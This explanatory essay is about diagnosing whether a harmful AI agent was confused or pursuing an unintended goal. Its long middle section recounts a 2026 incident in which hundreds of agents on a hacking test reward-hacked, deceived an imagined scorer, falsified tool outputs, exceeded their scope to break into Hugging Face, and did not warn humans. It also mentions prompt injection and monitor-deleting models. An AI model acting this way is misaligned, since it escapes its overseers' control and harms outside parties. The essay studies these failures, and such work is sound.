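# Reasoning traces, activation probes and hidden-objective audits as emergency diagnostics of AI intent

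## Confusion, goal pursuit and the tools that might tell them apart

Diagnosing AI intent means finding out whether an AI system caused harm because it misjudged its situation while trying to do what people had asked, or because it competently pursued something nobody had asked for. It mostly concerns AI agents, which use a large language model to carry out tasks on their own with tools such as browsers, databases and purchasing accounts. Researchers have started to call the general practice model forensics. Its evidence comes from the text a model writes while it works (a reasoning trace), the numbers inside the network (which an activation probe reads) and structured searches for an undisclosed goal (a hidden-objective audit). These methods come mostly from research settings, where an investigator can take weeks, but an emergency allows much less time.

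Suppose a hospital network has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. A flood closes the port through which most supplies arrive, and nothing in the agent's training resembled this. Within an hour, the agent orders six times the usual volume of intravenous fluid, cancels transfers promised to two smaller clinics, and skips a standing rule that large orders need a human signature. Suppliers begin to ration. The operator on duty can keep the agent running and correct it with better data or a clearer instruction, or she can revoke its credentials and do the purchasing by telephone. If the agent was only confused, revoking its credentials takes away her fastest purchasing system when she needs it most, but if it is pursuing a different goal, correcting it leaves its access in place and alerts it that she has noticed its behavior.

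### Three explanations for the same order

The agent may simply lack the skill. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The best set-up cut average costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But repeated runs of an identical game diverged, orders swung more widely the further up the chain an agent sat, and an agent that had run out of stock could respond with an excessively large order. Two of the models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Since incompetent agents also place oversized orders and break rules, neither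 the sixfold order nor the skipped signature is much evidence of a hidden goal.

Or the agent may be serving the hospitals faithfully but acting on a false premise. A faulty stock feed might show the warehouse as empty, or the agent might have read the signature rule as applying only in ordinary weeks. Its plan would then make sense given that premise, and a capable agent would carry it out well.

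Or it may be competently pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Suppose its training rewarded it for supplying patients, and in every training scenario a full warehouse meant well-supplied patients. An agent that had learned "keep the warehouse full" would have scored as well as one that had learned the real task. In a shortage the two goals conflict, and this agent fills the warehouse while the clinics go short.

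Lack of skill and false belief both count as confusion, because the system is still trying to do its job. The warehouse-filling agent is a case of goal pursuit.

### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers have produced the same pattern as the warehouse example in much simpler systems. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one agent that failed in two different ways. Another team had used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train it to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode. An expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in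 the wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle, although it was losing reward the whole way and could observe the losses. It could still navigate well, but it used that skill to follow its partner rather than to visit the spheres in the correct order.

Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for failures of this second sort, in which the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits a different goal that produced good results in training. This can happen even when the reward contains no mistake, as in the sphere experiment. An agent there that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the anti-expert ran up a large negative score. Emergencies are well suited to trigger such failures because goals that had always coincided can diverge for the first time.

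Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the distinction a mathematical form. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Compute how probable it would be if an agent optimising some reward $R$ had produced it, averaged over candidate rewards according to their prior plausibility:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

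The same calculation for "devices", fixed policies with no goal, gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The system's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal $R$ a probability proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

No responder will run this calculation on a purchasing agent. The researchers computed it explicitly only in a small grid world, and they call one natural way of defining the agent term intractable. The calculation does show that a single episode is limited evidence of an agent's goal, because several rewards may fit the same trajectory. Their best-known agent learned a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored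 it and ran to the end. It could have been trying to go right or to reach the wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right".

The formula does not separate a false belief from a wrong goal, and this gap matters more for emergencies. An agent that wanted the coin but wrongly believed it was at the end would run exactly the same route. It would look goal-directed and earn little reward, so the formula would classify its behavior as goal misgeneralization.

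### Why the act does not settle the question, and why it matters

Real systems show the same ambiguity. In 2025 security researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that the public facts fit two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the commands hidden in the email from its user's requests, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require the detailed activity logs and the model's reasoning trace, neither of which is public.

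Where investigators did have that material, the alarming interpretation has often proved wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten episodes of worrying behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in web search results, and the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated results instead, which looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf. In fact, the model had taken the planted text for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. Ten cases picked to make a point don't give a base rate, and the essay also warns that a capable misaligned model would tend to act where it had plausible deniability. Still, the cases are a reason to treat confusion as the likelier explanation until there is specific evidence against it.

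More than one explanation can also apply at once. An agent can pursue an unauthorised goal because of a false belief, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, where, by LaNeave's account, agents tried to erase evidence because they feared a check that nobody had programmed. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for real incidents of AI scheming, treats the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals as inherently blurred for current models. It predicts that innocent explanations for some behaviours will become less plausible as models improve.

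The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks the skill needs a narrower job. In the Beer Game, a budget cap that stopped orders from exceeding available funds curbed panic buying without any retraining. An agent with a false belief needs a repaired data feed or a restated instruction, followed by a check that its behaviour changes. If an agent has its own goal, the first step is to remove its access, because it may treat any softer measure as an obstacle. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was only trying to make the system faster, but a model that was deliberately subverting its monitoring will find a way round the filter.

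An operator will usually have to respond to a fault before she knows whether it was a mistake or subversion, so she needs a decision rule as well as a diagnosis. If she always assumes subversion, she will keep shutting down useful systems, but if she always assumes a mistake, she will eventually let a subversive system try again.

### What "intent" means

Intent here means a stable objective that explains and predicts a system's behaviour across situations, whether or not the system has consciousness, feelings or desires. Shah and colleagues similarly consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

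This is looser than some definitions in use. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls an act misaligned only if the system knew that it violated the user's intent. The CoinRun agent had no such knowledge, but under the looser definition it still counts as pursuing an unintended goal. For an operator, the looser definition comes first, because an agent that will keep draining the clinics has to be stopped whether or not it knows it is violating the user's intent. Knowledge matters for what comes next, because a system that knows it is breaking the rules has a reason to hide what it is doing.

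The definition could also fail to apply. A model may have no stable objective, only a scatter of tendencies, and the essay raises the possibility that one circuit drives an act while another registers disapproval of it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They run a model on the same task many times (at least 30 in most of their experiments) and split its error in two:

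$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the pull towards one particular wrong result, and variance is the scatter between runs. Across the tasks and frontier models the researchers tested, variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or acted. When sampled repeatedly on a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. The researchers conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

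The models studied all date from 2025, so the trend may not hold for newer ones. Although high variance counts against a stable objective, low variance does not establish one, because a model that misreads an instruction the same way every time will also produce consistent errors.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about the opposite mistake, in which researchers conclude that a system has an objective because their concepts were loose or their experiments never tested a cause. They want stronger evidence before anyone uses such findings to make decisions about deployment or regulation. An operator in a crisis can't wait for evidence that strong, but she can avoid announcing, on the basis of one odd order, that a machine has turned against its owners.

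### Three ways of looking

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on its way to an answer or an action. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an agent that saw demand jump from about 100 units to 273 and then fall to 170 wrote that this confirmed a "sustained high-demand regime". A reader can check that claim against the sales data to see whether the agent was working from a false premise. Reading a trace requires only access to the text, but the developer or the company that deployed the agent may hold traces that other people cannot see. A trace may also leave out what actually produced the behaviour, so *Model Incrimination*, which investigates worrying behaviour in six test environments, treats traces as a source of hypotheses and tests those hypotheses by changing the environment.

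An activation probe reads a model's internal computation instead of its text. As a network processes each word or fragment, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that detects one property from them. To build one, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit weights so that a weighted sum is high for one kind and low for the other. On a new case, the probe gives a score for that property but doesn't identify the objective the model is pursuing. It also requires access to the network while it runs, so a customer who can only exchange text with the model needs the developer's help to use one. Other methods analyse the activations in more detail. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, describe an earlier study in which Wang and colleagues compared a model's internal features before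 and after a harmful round of extra training, then adjusted the features that had changed most to see which caused the bad behaviour. This method requires both versions of the model.

A hidden-objective audit examines the model as a whole, whereas a reasoning trace or probe score comes from a particular run. Auditors may interview the model, set up tempting situations, inspect its internals or search its training data, with each method requiring more access than the last. Asking the model outright is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to confess when asked. In a companion post, Sheshadri and colleagues compare how much different tools help by varying the set available to an AI agent that conducts the audits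 itself. The hospital could use an audit to find out whether its agent has a standing preference for full warehouses, but an audit is the hardest of the three diagnostics to complete in an afternoon.

### Many systems failing at once

Other agents might be failing at the same time as the hospital's. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world that has delegated so much to automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, takes a few systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and they misbehave. Their misbehaviour and the reactions of frightened people make the disturbance worse, which pushes more systems outside their training conditions.

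So far this is confusion on a large scale, but Christiano adds a mechanism that involves goal pursuit. Some systems may have behaved well only because good behaviour earned them influence, and that incentive disappears once recovery is impossible. He concedes that the immediate consequences might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown of a complex system, in which case every organisation in the region would face the same problem as the operator.

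The essay is an argument without data, and Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely to come true. There is some experimental support for the way it describes failures spreading. In the Beer Game, unstable decisions propagated up the chain and compounded over time even when Long and colleagues held customer demand fixed, so agents can generate a cascade with no outside shock. A hundred simultaneous failures would therefore be weak evidence of a shared goal, let alone of coordination. If a hundred companies run the same model and feed it the same strange data, they should expect similar mistakes. They would also all be asking the same developer for logs at the same time.

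### Minutes of disruption, months of explanation

Financial markets have already been through a fast failure of automated systems, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In roughly 36 minutes, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. One large seller had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. The journal article *The Flash Crash* quotes the official findings that the program sold about 35,000 of these, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that prices then steadied and began to recover, and that the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

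The two US market regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the market disruption of 6 May 2010, which lasted about half an hour. Their full findings, the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, are dated 30 September 2010 on the CFTC's page, 147 days after the disruption. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that staff had worked "tirelessly", combing data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the day. The cause was still disputed after the report, and later explanations have included deliberate manipulation.

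Diagnosing a single AI agent would probably take less than five months. The regulators had to reconstruct an entire market and defend their account in public, whereas a developer with complete logs of one agent would have much less to reconstruct. But the agent could be harder to diagnose in another respect, because a selling program has no reasoning to interpret and no learned objective to uncover. The five-second pause required no diagnosis because market conditions triggered it, regardless of the sellers' reasons.

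## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what a full diagnosis took

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a test of hacking skill to complete alone, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Afterwards OpenAI needed to know whether the agents had misunderstood the test or had knowingly gone after something else. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account of the agents' motives, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 44 days after the attack ended. They worked from the raw reasoning traces of more than a thousand agents, far better evidence than most responders could expect.

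In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must break in using only that flaw. As proof, it must return a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside the target. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that should have had no contact with the internet or each other. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. But the sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory, and the agents found each other through it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

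### The agents' clock

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help inside Artifactory, where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting the flags because the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by a forbidden route. Most of their activity over the next two days went into collective projects to fool that scorer.

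The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials publicly visible on the internet and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked servers) less than 13 hours later.

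The attack then faded, partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before it learned whose they were.

### The responders' clock

OpenAI had a good chance to diagnose the behaviour two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which one machine checks others for ports that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

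OpenAI does not explain that advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, so a port sweep looked normal. The staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing, but that did not explain why agents that should have been working alone were writing to each other. The staff might have found out by reading a few reasoning traces. On 26 June, the first agent believed to have gained administrator access to Artifactory had already noted in its trace that agents with different tasks were using a bulletin board to help one another.

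On 4 July the agents' traffic took down Artifactory, and responders investigating the next day found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and by 6 July had a rebuilt version running with the known weakness blocked. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at this point that a message board existed, although on-call staff had identified one eight days earlier. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

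Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the July attack by itself. The July agents belonged to new runs, and OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when agents already had an unsanctioned board, so it may have learned the habit before ExploitGym began. A correct diagnosis would have been more useful than a stop, because OpenAI would have learned that its model looked for other agents and for ways out. The repairs of early July treated the problem as a faulty server. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it estimates that the live monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

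The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It concerned agents moving through OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. They had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

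On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. This evidence left little doubt about who the attacker was, about nine days after the agents first ran code on a Hugging Face machine. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads of every model in the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. Both companies had contained the agents before the outside investigation into motive began.

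### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

They needed the computing because the record was too large for three people to read. A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The message board held 1.2 million entries, from which the team recovered more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The investigators gave most of the work to analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for a specified behaviour, such as trying to deceive a human, and picked out excerpts for them to check. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

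The first visit lasted until 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more at their request, but they received the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. Their analysis agents checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, which was enough to find strong evidence that the agents in the transcripts often knew they were breaking the rules, but not enough to establish much else. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts or how much was missing.

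On 5 and 6 August they returned to the same roughly 285 transcripts with more time. They searched the whole set, decoded shared files, and began matching messages to the agents that had written and read them. By the end they understood much better how the agents reasoned about ethical limits, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been.

The matching also showed that they could see only a small part of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so even a larger set chosen the same way would have been a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was.

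For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of every ExploitGym run by either model that mentioned the main message board between 7 and 13 July, 1,196 in all. With the earlier set, the investigators then had about 1,300. The analysis agents could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that had sent them, and the investigators estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of agent activity on the board.

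They could reconstruct who had assigned work to whom, and how the earlier projects had led to the attack, only at this stage. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising hundreds of others. They had mistaken it for a stage of some large project. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, and that an earlier search for deception had missed this.

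The investigation took 28 days from agreement to publication, and the team spent about six of them on site. Much of the rest went to writing, waiting for fuller data, and several rounds of comments and redactions from OpenAI. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, then supplied a narrower but nearly complete version 12 days later. Because analysis agents did the reading, the pace depended more on access to the records than on reading speed.

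### What the traces showed about motive

To study motive, the investigators had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment, about 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. It labelled each reason an agent gave for joining, and one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
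| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent also assigned each a primary motive. This was understanding the scorer in about 60% of cases and finding solutions or other agents' records in roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI instead emphasizes the models' attempts to find or steal the solutions.

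The labels are not enough to firmly establish which account is right. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two labels, and an agent might have wanted records of other runs for either purpose. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives are often ambiguous. Either way, the agent wanted a pass it had not earned, so the difference hardly affects whether this was confusion or goal pursuit. It would matter to a responder trying to predict the agent's next move, because an agent that only wants an answer has less reason to continue once it has one.

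The traces showed more clearly whether the agents knew they were out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. In the samples they checked, the investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access, but a third vetoed the idea as social engineering. The second agent obeyed the veto, although it was working from a hacked machine at the time. Such restraint was rare. More typically, an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

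The investigators also searched every transcript for agents that tried to warn a human or considered it. The search produced ten hits, three to six of them genuine, but none of the agents went on to warn a human. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw nobody to report to and did not look for a way to do it. A few posted their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

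### Why it was both error and purpose

Much of this behavior came from confusion. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked their transcripts, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to get around that check. OpenAI had not set one up, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag that agents on the board had already learned to produce on the first night.

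A responder who corrected the agents' false belief about the scorer might have ended the attack, but the agents would still have cheated. They would presumably have submitted the computed flag, which their instructions also ruled out. They were competently pursuing a passing score by means they knew were forbidden, and OpenAI never intended that goal. The goal explains why they cheated, and the false belief largely explains why the cheating reached another company's servers.

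OpenAI's search through old training records suggests that the goal came from training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure also became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs. Training had rewarded the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas the sphere-following agent described earlier learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

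Two findings complicate the idea that the agents had a single stable objective. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. An agent interested only in its own score would not do this unless it thought it had already lost that chance. Some did think so, but others described their help as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain settings, and they may have mistaken other agents' requests for legitimate instructions, which would be another case of confusion.

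The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up, which complicates the diagnosis. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from its public products. If that also holds for the research model, the test conditions had as much to do with the attack as any settled aim in the model.

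### Gaps in the record

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which made it hard to establish which agent had copied which. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The checks also over-represented stretches of transcript where known times were plentiful. One apparent act of tampering was dated to before the message board existed, which the investigators think is probably a mistake.

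Some activity was missing altogether, because the agents' environments occasionally reset and some transcripts broke off early. Each reset wiped the latest part of the record and of the agent's own memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets alone erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after discovering the board.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. Judging by their reasoning, the agents did this to deceive the imagined scorer. A separate search found no sign of agents planning to doctor their reasoning traces for the same purpose. The agents therefore seem to have falsified the record of their actions but not the record of their reasoning, so an investigator who trusted the action log and dismissed the reasoning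 would have been misled in those places.

The analysis agents also made errors. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had the approval of the other agents on the board.

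This leniency weakens one of the more reassuring findings, that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this finding, which had taken part in the attack, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI's researchers, whose own searches for severe deception were unfinished, told the team they had found nothing notable so far.

### Terms of access

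OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed on seven questions with the team. The questions did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which had set off the alert of 19 July, fell outside the dates. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

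An obvious objection to the inquiry is that OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the records and edited the findings about its own accident. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew a report like theirs could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI made no redactions important to them except those marked in the text.

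Some of the evidence supports the investigators. They could measure how complete the transcripts were by tracing random messages, instead of just taking OpenAI's word for it. The fuller records that OpenAI then provided revealed falsified outputs nobody on the team had known about. The excluded questions seem a more serious loss than the redactions. The investigators had agreed not to address whether the same agents would do something worse in another setting, which is close to what a responder most needs to know.

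The investigators also had no access to the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a model that has just broken into another company, but it ruled out some of the most informative tests. They could not rerun an episode with an added line explaining how the scorer really worked, to see whether the model would still attack, and they could not apply a probe to its activations. OpenAI describes reviewing reasoning, actions and outputs across millions of past runs, but mentions no analysis of activations. It moved the model into restricted storage and did not report deleting it, so these tests may still be possible.

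## Securing the record: which logs exist and how long they are kept

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, so one company held almost all the evidence about them. The hospital with the purchasing agent would have to collect its evidence from several companies. It might rent the agent from a software firm that pays a developer to use a model running in a cloud company's data centre. Each company holds a different part of the record and deletes it on its own schedule. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, although other firms often built the software around them.

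### From the order to the activations

The agent's outputs are the easiest evidence to secure, because its orders and cancellations are in the hospital's purchasing system and the suppliers have copies. These records are needed to establish what the agent did and when, but they are little help in explaining why it did it.

Tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software, reveal more, provided the log includes the replies. For example, the stock feed's replies would confirm or rule out a false report of an empty warehouse. Whoever runs the agent's scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools) normally holds these logs. This is the hospital if it built the agent, or the software firm if the hospital rents it. The tool's server often has a second copy, which is worth getting because an agent may be able to tamper with its own log, as the July agents did.

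Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary might show that the agent believed the warehouse was empty. It could also omit the one sentence in which the agent noticed the signature rule and decided to ignore it, which would be the best evidence that this was more than a mistake.

The developer normally holds the raw reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered interfaces that return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends the encrypted block back on the next turn so that the model can continue its reasoning, but the customer can't read it. An engineer tidying the logs might easily mistake these blocks for gibberish and delete them. If the developer has agreed to store nothing, the blocks may be the only surviving copy of the raw trace, although the customer would still need the developer to decrypt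 them.

A rerun or a probe is of little use on the wrong model, so the hospital also needs the exact model version and its settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any request) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. A product name doesn't reliably identify the model, because a company can change the model behind it. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the Index, selects its OpenAI model automatically, so a customer may not know which model placed an order. The developer or cloud provider should have the version on record. For a closed model, the developer also controls the weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

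Activations are the last layer. Only a company that runs the model can record them, and almost nobody does.

### Storing activations and recomputing them

The obstacle is size. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Take a model with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, with two bytes for each number:

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB per token}$$

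Storing the activations for a million tokens would therefore take about 1.3 TB. The tokens, stored as four-byte codes, would take 4 MB, over 300,000 times less. Suppose the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the July investigation averaged five million tokens each. Their activations would fill about 8.5 petabytes, and their tokens about 26 GB. The activation figures are underestimates, because they count only one list per layer and leave out the intermediate results inside each layer.

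Fortunately, an investigator can usually recompute activations later. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the weights and the text so far determine them:

$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t;\, \theta)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, the $x$ terms are the tokens up to that point, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Chance normally enters only when the model picks its next token, and the transcript records that choice, so the investigator can recompute these numbers by feeding the saved tokens through the same weights. This generally takes less time than the original run because the model can process a known text many tokens at a time. She can also save only the numbers she needs, and one layer for a 10,000-token passage takes up about 164 MB.

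An investigator can recompute a model's activations from saved text only if that text is exactly what the model processed, including the system prompt, the raw reasoning and every tool reply. Running the model on a summary would produce different activations. Agents on long tasks also discard or compress older text to make room for new text, so she needs the text as it stood at each step. She also needs the original weights, since even a small round of extra training changes them.

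The recomputed numbers may still differ from the originals, usually only slightly, because different hardware, or the same hardware handling a different mix of requests, can round differently. Even a small difference could push a probe score across an alarm threshold if the score was already close, so it is sensible to repeat the measurement and see whether the result holds.

Providers briefly cache numbers called keys and values, which the model calculates from its activations, to avoid reprocessing a long prompt that a customer sends repeatedly. OpenAI keeps these encrypted for at most 24 hours. Losing the cache does little harm if the tokens and weights survive, because the model can use them to recalculate it. In an emergency, the hospital should therefore concentrate on saving the exact text and getting the developer to keep the weights.

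### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues used the possible causes of an incident to work out which records an investigator would need. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training data, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to notice information, understand it, choose well or carry out its choice. The researchers use "cognitive" as a label for observable flaws, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

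They then matched these causes to three groups of records: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. In their scheme, user prompts and outside information help identify only contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help identify only system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and log metadata such as timestamps help identify all three kinds of cause, so omitting the reasoning from a log is a serious loss.

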